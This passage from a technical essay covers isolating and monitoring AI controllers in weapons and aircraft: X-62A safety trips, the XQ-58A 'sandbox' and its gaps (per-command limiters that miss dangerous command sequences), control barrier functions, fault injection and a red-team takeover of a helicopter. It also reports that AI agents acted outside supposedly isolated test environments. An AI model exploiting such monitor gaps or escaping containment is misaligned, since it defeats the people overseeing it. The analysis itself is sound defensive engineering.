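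When the researchers tested the front zones at close to the rover's top speed of 3 metres a second, the rover stopped before the wall. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. To simulate an attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more and entered the first two zones, but the speed limits held and it finished the course. More than 99% of round trips between the virtual machines took 10 microseconds or less, so communication was not a bottleneck.

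These results support the basic design but do not show that it would work in a weapon. The published plots show individual runs, not a success rate over hundreds of attempts. The researchers simulated the attack with an input they had built for the purpose, so they did not test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor. Both networks were small enough to run without a graphics chip, but a target recogniser may well need one. Three of the seven authors also have ties to Accelerat, which makes CLARE.

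Choosing the limits for the rover was also hard. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so cautious zones at the sides would have stopped the rover repeatedly for no reason. The researchers made those zones smaller and relied on the network's normal speed limit of 1 metre a second.

### Choosing a safe state for a weapon

A rover that stops for no reason only wastes time. If an offensive weapon holds fire, the target may escape, but the crew can usually try again. A defensive weapon that holds fire may get the people it protects killed.

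On 25 February 1991, a US Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time. The computer counted tenths of a second from when it was switched on and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for a calculation. After about 100 hours the error was 0.34 seconds, so the radar searched 687 metres from the right place.

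The failure did not involve an add-on module. The computer was still running, so a heartbeat or watchdog would not have detected the fault. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and took only 60 to 90 seconds. But a Scud flying at 3,750 miles an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in that time, so crews would have had to choose a quiet moment or have another battery cover for them. Four days before the attack, the Army had warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

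Poor isolation may have made the fault harder to find. US commanders had refused to connect external data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders could shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders, and their data revealed the problem two weeks before the attack.

NATO requires at least one safe state for each phase of a system's operation, so the safe state can differ between attack and defence. It also calls for systems to fall back to reduced capability when parts fail, so the safe state need not be "off". The table lists some plausible safe states.

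| Situation when the module fails | Possible fallback | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gun mount in maintenance | Cut power to the motors | The technician has to start again |
| Gun mount attacking a vehicle | Stop the barrel and let the operator aim | The target may escape |
| Gun defending against incoming missiles | Keep tracking with a simpler radar program | More misses, or a shot at the wrong object |
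| Armed drone in flight | Hold fire and let the flight autonomy fly to a safe area | Other aircraft lose its support |
| Missile already launched | Continue to the last confirmed target, or divert to empty ground | Civilians may have moved into the target area, or the attack fails |

For the defensive gun, the simpler program must be ready before the recogniser fails, because there is no time to load it while a missile approaches. False alarms also matter more, because each needless switch to the simpler program makes an interception less likely.

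Crews sometimes need to keep fighting with a safeguard switched off, using an override that military engineers call a "battle short". NATO allows one if designers have analysed which conditions the crew can safely override and nobody can activate it by accident or without authorization. NASA requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a safeguard. On the gun mount, the control should be a physical switch that no add-on module can access.

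If designers provide no acceptable override, crews may improvise one. The US military's *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* describes a Navy program that left a file editor in its operating system for maintenance staff. Sailors found the editor and used it to fix problems. One fix also disabled a safety interlock and could have led to an accidental weapon launch, though none occurred.

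## Flight tests of AI controllers inside safety limits

Since December 2022, the US Air Force has let AI fly a full-sized fighter, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that its Test Pilot School in California can program to handle like other aircraft. The setup works much like Simplex, with an ordinary F-16 and a human pilot as the fallback.

### The X-62A's safety trips

Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) describes a typical flight. A safety pilot in the back seat flies to the right height and speed. The person in front starts the simulation system, which controls how the jet handles, and uses a tablet to load an AI agent. The agent is a program that decides how to fly, and it runs on a Lockheed Martin system that can host software from different suppliers. Pressing a button then gives the agent control.

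The safety trips monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation publication The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* that the limits allow only part of what an F-16 can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things still look bad just after a trip and then slowly improve.

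Engineers proved the trips in the late 1990s and did not change them when they upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022. Gray considered this very important because it meant "completely unproven robots" could fly behind a proven barrier. He said every AI test had carried a "low risk" rating, meaning no more risk than normal F-16 flying.

A crash in the agent should not disable the F-16's own controls. The simulation system runs alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it, according to *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) by Calspan, which helps operate the aircraft. The safety pilot can switch the experimental systems off at any time. It is less clear which computer runs the trips. Chris Cotting, the school's research director, told Breaking Defense that the simulation system disengages itself, while Calspan describes the aircraft disengaging it. The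 difference matters because the upgrade also moved the aircraft to a Linux-based operating system, and if the trips and the agent depended on the same copy of Linux, one crash could stop both.

### What the agents have done

In the first flights, AI agents from four organisations flew the aircraft against simulated opponents. In *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

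In 2023, AI agents flew mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet of them. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. This is good evidence that developers can update software quickly when it is behind a fixed barrier.

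The safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That is a good sign for the agents, but it is little evidence about the automatic trips, because Kohler does not say how often the trips activated. According to The Aviationist, Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion agent has since completed over 100 test points in a project the company announced in February 2026. Pilots could again disengage the agent.

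The X-62A's risk is low partly because it has a pilot on board, which a combat drone would not. Tripping a safety limit also ends whatever the agent was doing, which could get a drone shot down if it was evading a missile.

### Looking for hazards before the XQ-58A flew

On 25 July 2023, agents trained by machine learning flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone with no cockpit, for the first time, on a three-hour flight in Florida. Earlier flights on the X-62A and millions of hours of simulation had prepared the agents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*.

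Before that flight, the test team looked for ways it could go wrong. Ryan Bowers, a flight test engineer, and John Thomas, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the results in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*. The drone and the agents came from separate development programmes, as is usual with an add-on module.

Their method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a way to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. The analysts first decide which losses to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe. Bowers and Thomas use the example of a drone that can abort its own landing, which is in the second row of the table. The other rows are invented.

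| How a command can be unsafe | Example: aborting a landing |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The drone keeps descending towards a blocked runway |
| Given when it causes danger | The drone aborts with too little fuel for another attempt |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The drone aborts after touchdown, with too little runway left to take off |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The drone stops climbing before it has cleared the trees |

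The analysts then ask why each unsafe command might occur. In the second row, the drone estimates the crosswind from its sideways motion through the air at altitude. The estimate is high, so the drone aborts the landing, although the wind at ground level is fine. The remote operator could force a landing but has a report of acceptable ground wind, so expects the drone to land by itself. Nothing has broken, but the drone runs out of fuel because it and the operator are using different wind information.

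The XQ-58A team treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time". They asked whether the protections around it could handle any command it might send, rather than trying to predict what the neural network would do. This approach is similar to Rushby's rule for shared memory. Retraining the agent doesn't invalidate the analysis, provided that the new version can send only the same kinds of command. However, the analysis doesn't show how likely any failure is.

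### The Autonomy Safety Sandbox

The agent controlled the drone's roll rate, throttle and load factor (lift divided by weight, measured in g). The team called the protections around the agent the Autonomy Safety Sandbox.

Command limiters on the drone acted on each of the agent's commands. An automatic cut-off disabled the agent if the drone went outside its speed or altitude limits, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time. The agent's developers had trained it to stay within the limits and to disable itself if it exceeded them. Test procedures also included briefings on how the agent might misbehave and limits at which the crew had to abort.

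Under the black-box assumption, some of these protections are worth much less than others, because an agent that could do anything could also ignore its training and fail to disable itself. The safety argument therefore has to rest on the drone's own mechanisms and the people supervising it.

The analysis found gaps in both. For example, the command limiters checked each command separately, so they could not stop dangerous combinations. In the invented sequence below, the drone starts in level flight at 200 metres a second, and every command is within its limits.

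| Time | Command | Permitted range | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | Roll right at 60 degrees a second | Up to 60 degrees a second either way | The drone banks 120 degrees and is partly upside down |
| 2 to 5 seconds | Pull 4 g | 0 to 4 g | The lift now points partly downwards and pulls the drone into a dive |
| 2 to 5 seconds | Full throttle | 0 to 100% | The dive gets faster |

Pulling 4 g in level flight would make the drone climb. At a bank of 120 degrees, half of that lift points down and adds to gravity, so the drone begins to accelerate downwards at 3 g. After three seconds it is descending at roughly 80 metres a second. The automatic cut-off would disable the agent when the drone reached its minimum altitude, but the drone would lose about another 160 metres in the two seconds it needed just to roll upright.

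The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so an agent could roll the drone left at 10 degrees a second, right at 20, left at 40 and right at 60, and each command would pass even though the swings were growing. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres as well as unsafe individual commands. To do that, the host has to predict where a command will take the aircraft, which is much harder than comparing a number with a limit.

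The team also could not easily change the altitude and speed limits in the automatic cut-off. Testers would normally check such a mechanism by setting a temporary limit, such as a minimum altitude of 15,000 feet, and flying down to it, which leaves room to recover if the cut-off fails. On the XQ-58A, they could have tested it only by flying up to the real limits. Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design. However, the agent must not be able to change the limits, just as the recogniser must not change the gun mount's turning limits.

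The analysis also found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the agent was flying the drone. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. A pilot who wrongly believed that the agent was flying might leave the drone with nobody in control, and one who wrongly believed that it was not flying might fail to disable a misbehaving agent. The remedy was to show the pilot the agent's status unambiguously.

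MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* includes the abstract of an earlier paper on the same work, which calls the possible results of this confusion "potentially catastrophic". The abstract adds that the manoeuvre for handing the drone back to its remote pilot created new risks. Before the pilot took over, the drone levelled its wings and nose and held its current speed. Flying straight and level is usually safe, but might not be with a crewed chase aircraft nearby.

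Bowers and Thomas judged the sandbox "effective but imperfect". The drone's design was already fixed, so the team had to cover some gaps with extra test procedures, which they found heavy-handed. They recommended using STPA during design instead. The gaps were found by studying the design, not from failures in flight, so the findings show that the gaps existed but not how often an agent would have encountered one. The analysis came after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews, so it is good evidence that those reviews can miss problems in how an AI module and its host interact.

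### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a way to restrain a controller without cutting it off. It measures the margin between the aircraft and a limit, and restricts how fast that margin may shrink. In its simplest form, the rule is

speed towards the limit ≤ k × remaining margin

where k is a constant that the designer chooses. If k is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above its minimum altitude may descend at up to 100 feet a second. At 100 feet above, it may descend at only 10 feet a second, and at the limit it may not descend at all. The aircraft can fly close to the limit, but it has to approach more and more slowly.

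The aircraft also needs room to slow down, so the margin has to be the distance to the edge of the recoverable region, not to the limit itself. That edge is hard to calculate for an aircraft.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails. During flight, it repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current position, so it does not calculate the whole recoverable region in advance. The aircraft's real margin is the smallest margin during the simulated turn. If that turn would cross a limit, the aircraft is already outside the recoverable region.

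Many barrier-function systems search for the safe command closest to the one the pilot gave. Guardrails uses less computation by blending the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup's share, λ, equals e^(−β × margin), where β sets how sharply the backup takes over. λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 at the edge. Suppose β is 1, the pilot rolls left towards forbidden airspace at 20 degrees a second, and the backup calls for 20 degrees a second to the right.

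| Margin | Backup's share | Resulting roll |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 18 degrees a second left |
| 1 | 37% | 5 degrees a second left |
| 0.5 | 61% | 4 degrees a second right |
| 0 | 100% | 20 degrees a second right |

At the edge of the recoverable region, the backup's share of the command is 100%, so the earlier objection that blending leaves a faulty controller some control does not apply there. Singletary and colleagues prove that the blended command keeps the aircraft inside the region as long as the aircraft behaves like their model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind.

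### Guardrails on the X-62A

The flights took place on the X-62A in September 2024, and the researchers published their results in March 2026. A human pilot tried to break the limits. Over five flights, the system completed all 14 planned test points, including those below.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | The load went over the limit by a fraction of a g |
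| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through the top limit, then the bottom | The aircraft stayed between them |
| A boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew along the boundary |
| A boundary, a minimum altitude and a g limit together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | The boundary and altitude limits held, with slight excesses of g |

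Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which is fair for altitude and position but generous for g, because the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit. Guardrails enforced that limit by clipping the command, as the XQ-58A's limiters did. The clipped command never exceeded 4 g, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model predicted. The researchers suggest adding a safety margin or using a better model.

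The flights exposed other weaknesses too. When the pilot pushed against the minimum altitude, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A sharper takeover would reduce this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control speed, and the researchers propose adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and the angle at which its wings meet the air. A system like this protects only the limits on its list, and an aircraft can obey all of them while getting into a different kind of trouble. (Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that turns this kind of control theory into products, so he has a commercial interest in the results.)

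Guardrails has not supervised an AI in any of these flights. The mathematics is the same for a human and an AI, and a test pilot who pushes against the limits on purpose is a demanding test. But an AI can change its commands many times a second, and the flights did not test whether rapid changes would make the bobbing worse. The evidence for a neural network comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system supervising a neural network that flew a detailed model of the X-62A. The simulated aircraft stayed safe once the researchers had tuned the system.

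In its April 2026 HAVE HOLIDAYS tests, the Air Force flew a third-party agent on the X-62A aircraft and tried out "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by users. In the Air Force's announcement, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler gives no results for the rules. He also does not say whether they were supervising the third-party agent or whether anyone tested them with an agent that tried to break them.

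## How isolation changes the reliability calculation

The host's crash rate depends on its own faults, how often the modules crash, how many of those crashes spread to the host, and faults in the isolation mechanism. A short formula combines these rates, although some of its inputs are hard to measure.

### The crash-rate formula

Suppose the gun mount runs three add-on modules: the recogniser, a mission planner and a program that predicts wear in the motors. Over T hours, the host crashes h × T times because of its own faults. The modules crash m × T times in total, where m is the sum of their crash rates. If a fraction e of those crashes escape and bring down the host, they add e × m × T host crashes. The isolation layer, meaning the kernel or hypervisor and its settings, adds i × T more when it fails by itself. Dividing the total by T gives

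host crash rate = h + (e × m) + i

and the average time between crashes is one divided by this rate.

In an invented example, the host's own faults crash it 0.00001 times an hour, or once in 100,000 hours. Each of the three modules crashes 0.01 times an hour, so together they crash 0.03 times an hour. The last column of the table adds an isolation layer that itself fails 0.000001 times an hour.

| Module crashes contained | Host crashes per hour, if the layer never fails by itself | Hours between host crashes | Hours between host crashes, if the layer also fails |
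|---|---|---|---|
| None (no isolation) | 0.03001 | 33 | No layer to fail |
| 99% | 0.00031 | 3,226 | 3,215 |
| 99.9% | 0.00004 | 25,000 | 24,390 |
| 100% | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 90,909 |

Containing 99% of module crashes makes the host nearly 100 times more reliable, but modules still cause 97% of its remaining crashes. Above about 99.97% containment, the host's own faults cause more crashes than the modules do, and engineers would gain more by improving the host.

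The isolation layer makes little difference in this example because it fails ten times less often than the host. A less reliable layer could undo much of the benefit of isolation. If the layer failed 0.0001 times an hour, a host with 99.9% containment would crash about every 7,100 hours instead of every 25,000.

### Measuring containment by injecting faults

To measure containment, engineers have to observe thousands of module crashes. In normal use, the three modules would take 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, to crash 3,000 times. Engineers therefore use fault injection, in which they deliberately put a fault into a program or the processor's state and record how far the effects spread.

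*Resilient Virtualized Systems Using ReHype* (2021) describes a fault-injection campaign on a hypervisor. Each run starts the hypervisor, its virtual machines and a test program, then injects one fault. The system has time to recover and finish the test program before the researchers collect the logs. For some faults, they also vary the timing by letting the hypervisor execute a random number of additional instructions, up to 20,000, before the injection. On the gun mount, engineers could have fire control follow a simulated target, inject a fault into the recogniser, and check whether fire control misses a pass or whether any of its memory changes.

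Engineers who cause 2,995 crashes and see none escape isolation can claim at least 99.9% containment with 95% confidence. If one crash in 1,000 escaped, the chance that n crashes in a row all stayed contained would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 crashes, and a worse system would be even less likely to pass. If engineers allow for one escape, they need about 4,740 crashes for the same claim.

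Estimating a rough percentage takes far fewer faults. *CHAOS* (2026), which describes a tool for injecting hardware faults into a simulated processor, gives 384 as the sample size needed for a 5% margin of error at 95% confidence. If the gun mount's engineers saw 384 crashes and no escapes, they could claim only about 99.2% containment.

The engineers must also count module crashes rather than injected faults, since many faults cause no visible failure. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, injected one fault at a time into two services of OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. In 6 of their 122 runs, the test never reached the faulty code. In another 51, the faulty code ran but caused no visible failure. The other 65 faults caused failures, and at that rate it would take about 5,600 injections to produce 3,000 failures.

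The isolation layer's own failure rate is harder to measure. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) describes tests that flipped random bits while Jailhouse, a small hypervisor, was running three of its central functions. In a few of these tests, a processor core stopped. Such tests show what happens after a fault in the layer, but not how often faults will occur in service.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

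The calculation of 3,000 crashes is valid only if injected faults spread the way real ones do. De Rosa and colleagues' results show that the choice of fault can greatly affect this spread. Some of their faults came from ProFIPy, a tool that makes small code changes by fixed rules, such as deleting a function call. The rest came from two language models trained on real bugs, which often changed more of the code. In OpenStack's storage service, all five visible failures caused by ProFIPy faults also affected another component, compared with only 4 of the 16 caused by the language models' faults.

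Those numbers are too small for a precise comparison, and OpenStack's services are designed to work together, so they are much less separate than partitions. But the researchers' explanation is plausible. A small fault can leave a program running long enough to pass on bad data, while a large one is more likely to stop it immediately. The fault's location also mattered. When both language models changed the same function, the effects spread equally far in 80% of cases in one service and 88% in the other, even though the failures often took different forms. Engineers should therefore inject faults into many parts of a module.

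The real faults in a delivered module are the ones its supplier's tests missed. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems. Up to 72% of the faults injected by a leading method were unrepresentative, because ordinary regression tests consistently caught them. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compares about 7,000 bugs that surfaced after release with the same number that developers caught earlier. The later bugs clustered in older code that developers had changed often. An engineer who picks lines at random for fault injection may test too little of that code.

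Suppliers may also refuse to hand over a module's source code. Testers can then imitate a faulty module by sending error codes or random values from it, but Natella, Winter and colleagues warn in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* that it is unclear whether such errors represent real software faults. So after 3,000 crashes without an escape, the engineers can claim 99.9% containment only for the kinds of fault they injected.

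### When supposedly independent parts fail together

The formula adds crash rates, which is safe even if several modules crash at once, provided that each crash is still as likely to be contained. Multiplying probabilities requires the much stronger assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a system has two recognisers, each wrong on one frame in 1,000, and accepts an aim point only when both agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same frame once in a million frames. If the same difficult frames cause errors in both, this could happen as often as once in 1,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

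*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on a weapon program. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

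The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded in more than 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Two versions from different universities failed 2,297 and 936 times. They failed on the same case 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

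Roughly half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, the program had to recognise when three radar points lay in a straight line, and more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not establish why so many faults were shared. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone, or compilers and tests may have caught more of the faults that were unique to one version.

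These were short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. Knight and Leveson also said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that multiple versions were useless. The result does mean that multiplying the versions' failure rates is unsafe without other evidence that they fail independently.

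Interest in N-version programming has returned because language models make extra versions of a program cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions written by one model could easily share its mistakes. Similarly, two recognisers trained on the same pictures may miss the same vehicles, and a shared camera gives them another common cause of failure.

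### Ariane 5, 1996

Identical copies of a program share all its faults. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its movement and orientation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the units had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other ready to take over.

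The failure began in a function that aligned the units before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On the earlier Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need the function to run during flight, but its engineers left it that way because the software had worked well on Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The programmers had protected some similar conversions but not this one. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, so the standby unit stopped, and about 0.05 seconds later the active unit stopped for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data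 as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The designers had concentrated on random hardware failures, which rarely strike two units at once. The board recommended that no software function should run in flight unless the rocket needs it, and that engineers should consider confining errors to the task where they arise. The second unit could not save this flight, but confinement might have, because both units could have kept reporting the rocket's orientation if the error had stopped only the alignment function.

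### The limit of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that measuring the failure rate of the whole system, which would avoid these assumptions, is impractical at the failure rates often required of life-critical systems. They considered a requirement of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

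Removing bugs during testing does not solve the problem, because each remaining bug tends to take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an earlier experiment and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Software that runs rarely is easier to test if each test is quick. If a program ran once a day in service and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to about 1.3 years. The gun mount's fire-control loop runs 50 times a second, so it would not benefit.

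A long test can also give false confidence that programs fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 0.00000003 failures an hour. The true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

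The rates in the gun mount example are less extreme, but some are still hard to prove. To claim a failure rate with 95% confidence, engineers need a failure-free test lasting about three divided by that rate.

| Part | Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 copies on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One add-on module | 0.01 | 300 | 3 hours |
| Host | 0.00001 | 300,000 | About 4 months |
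| Isolation layer | 0.000001 | 3 million | About 3.4 years |

Even these times are valid only if the tests resemble real use, and 100 copies tracking the same simulated target would add little evidence. Confidence in the isolation layer therefore has to come largely from its small size, proofs such as seL4's, and long use in other systems. None of these gives a measured failure rate, so the value of i is partly a judgement.

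### Different standards of evidence for different software

If isolation contains 99.9% of module crashes, a host running three modules that each crash once every 100 hours will crash about once every 25,000 hours. Without isolation, each module would have to crash only once every 100,000 hours to achieve the same result. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 failure-free hours of testing per module instead of 300, and the test would have to be repeated for a new version of the recogniser.

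Safety standards allow software of different criticality to share a computer if it meets conditions on separation. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) compared several of these standards. Under DO-178C, the civil standard for aircraft software, a component in one partition should not contaminate another's code, data, or input and output, and may use a shared processor only during its scheduled time. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, forbids software with no safety role from changing data that other software uses. The paper found that the standards set out such properties but give evaluators little precise guidance on testing them.

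Isolation also makes the analysis simpler. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if the calculation includes few interacting components and their failures interact in simple ways. In the gun mount's formula, each module contributes only its crash rate. If all the programs shared memory, the engineers would also have to consider whether a fault in the mission planner could change how the recogniser fails.

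The strict standard still applies to the host, the isolation layer and any other software that the fire-control loop relies on. A lower standard for a module is safe only where the barriers contain its failures or the host's checks catch them.

### Crash rate and mission success

Isolation protects the host from the modules but does not make the modules crash less often. In a ten-hour mission, the host with 99.9% containment has about a 0.04% chance of crashing, while the recogniser has about a 10% chance. If the crew needs the recogniser to run without interruption, the mission fails about one time in ten.

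Restarting the recogniser reduces this loss. If a restart takes 30 seconds and the recogniser crashes once in 100 hours, it is unavailable for less than 0.01% of the time. That average could be misleading in combat, because the crowded frames most likely to crash the recogniser may come when the crew most needs it.

A recogniser can also miss its target without crashing. Suppose it finds the right vehicle in 90% of missions. Raising containment from 99.9% to 99.99% would cut the chance of a host crash from 0.04% to 0.013%, but would raise the mission success rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. Improving recognition to 91% would add about 40 times as much. This comparison doesn't account for the severity of each failure. A missed vehicle may mean one lost engagement, while a host crash could leave the crew unable to aim at all.

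## What isolation does when a module is hostile

If only one recogniser crash in 1,000 escapes isolation, accidental crashes will rarely affect the gun mount's host. But an intruder who controls the recogniser and knows how to cause that one crash can bring down the host at will. The crash-rate formula can't cover this case, because deliberate crashes don't happen at a steady rate that engineers could measure.

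Suppose the host's age check has a bug that appears for only one of the roughly 4.3 billion frame numbers a 32-bit field can hold. A faulty recogniser sending ten random numbers a second would take nearly 14 years, on average, to send that number. An intruder who has read the host's code can send it in the first message.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished between real protection and features that prevent mistakes. A computer may have enough features of the second kind to stop almost every accident and still have no security. They called security a negative requirement because designers have to show that no unauthorised use is possible, which means anticipating every threat. Designers also usually can't estimate how much work an attack would take, since that may depend on how long someone needs to find a programming error.

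Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) points out that before embedded computers had network connections, engineers could safely assume that failures were random and independent. But an attacker can coordinate failures, for instance by crashing every recogniser in a unit just as a battle starts.

An intruder might take over the recogniser through a maintenance device, a flaw in its image software or its supplier's computers. Software can also exceed its limits without an intruder. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents had acted outside test environments thought to be isolated.

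### What a hostile recogniser can still reach

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. The designers can apply this principle to the gun mount by assuming that an intruder controls everything in the recogniser's partition and then listing what the intruder can still do.

| What the recogniser has | What an intruder can do with it | What limits the harm |
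|---|---|---|
| Read access to camera frames | See what the camera sees | The recogniser has no network access to send images out |
| Write access to the aim-point channel | Report a false position or leave out a real vehicle | The host's checks, the operator's consent and the cam switch |
| A window of processor time | Stop working, or fill the cache just before fire control runs | The kernel's timer and the spare time in fire control's window |
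| The right to make requests to the kernel | Search for a flaw in the kernel | The kernel's small size and its proofs |

The second row is the most worrying. The host's checks can reject an absurd aim point, but they can't stop a hostile recogniser from leaving a vehicle out of its report.

The list also helps designers judge requests for more privileges. Suppose the supplier asks for a network connection so that the recogniser can send back diagnostic data. With that connection, the intruder could send out the camera's images and receive new instructions during a battle. A small file that technicians collect between missions would give the supplier much of the same data without a live connection.

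Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access unless a rule allows it. If an engineer forgets to list a permission, the module stops working and somebody notices, whereas a forgotten prohibition may leave a gap open for years because the module still works normally.

### The helicopter that testers took over

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested these ideas on two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. The Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter, 32 feet long, that can fly autonomously or with a pilot. Its flight computer controls the aircraft, while its mission computer communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. The original mission software had about 87,000 lines of C++ and ran on Linux.

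DARPA hired professional testers from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS to attack both aircraft (Aviation Today, 2016). In 2013 they attacked the original helicopter and, according to Klein and colleagues, gained enough access to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that this took less than an hour. The testers got in through configuration and memory problems involving third-party components, which is the danger that add-on modules pose. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

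### Four steps to a divided mission computer

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4 with help from the researchers. Klein and colleagues give a simplified account of the work in four steps.

In the first step, the engineers moved all the mission software, unchanged, into a single virtual machine on top of seL4. This alone added no protection. The camera software still shared a copy of Linux with the program that sent commands to the flight computer, so an intruder could move from one to the other without seL4 being able to stop them. seL4 also had to let the virtual machine's commands through to the flight computer, because the helicopter needed them to carry out its mission. The gun mount would have the same problem if its designers put the recogniser and the fire-control loop in one virtual machine. The step was useful only because it gave the engineers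 a working system that they could then divide.

In the second step, the engineers split the software into two virtual machines, one for the ground link and mission management and the other for the camera and Wi-Fi. A small separate program managed the network connection that both needed. An intruder in the camera software now had to get through a declared channel to reach anything else, so the engineers kept these channels as narrow as they could. More partitions would have strengthened the isolation but required more messages between partitions and more rewriting.

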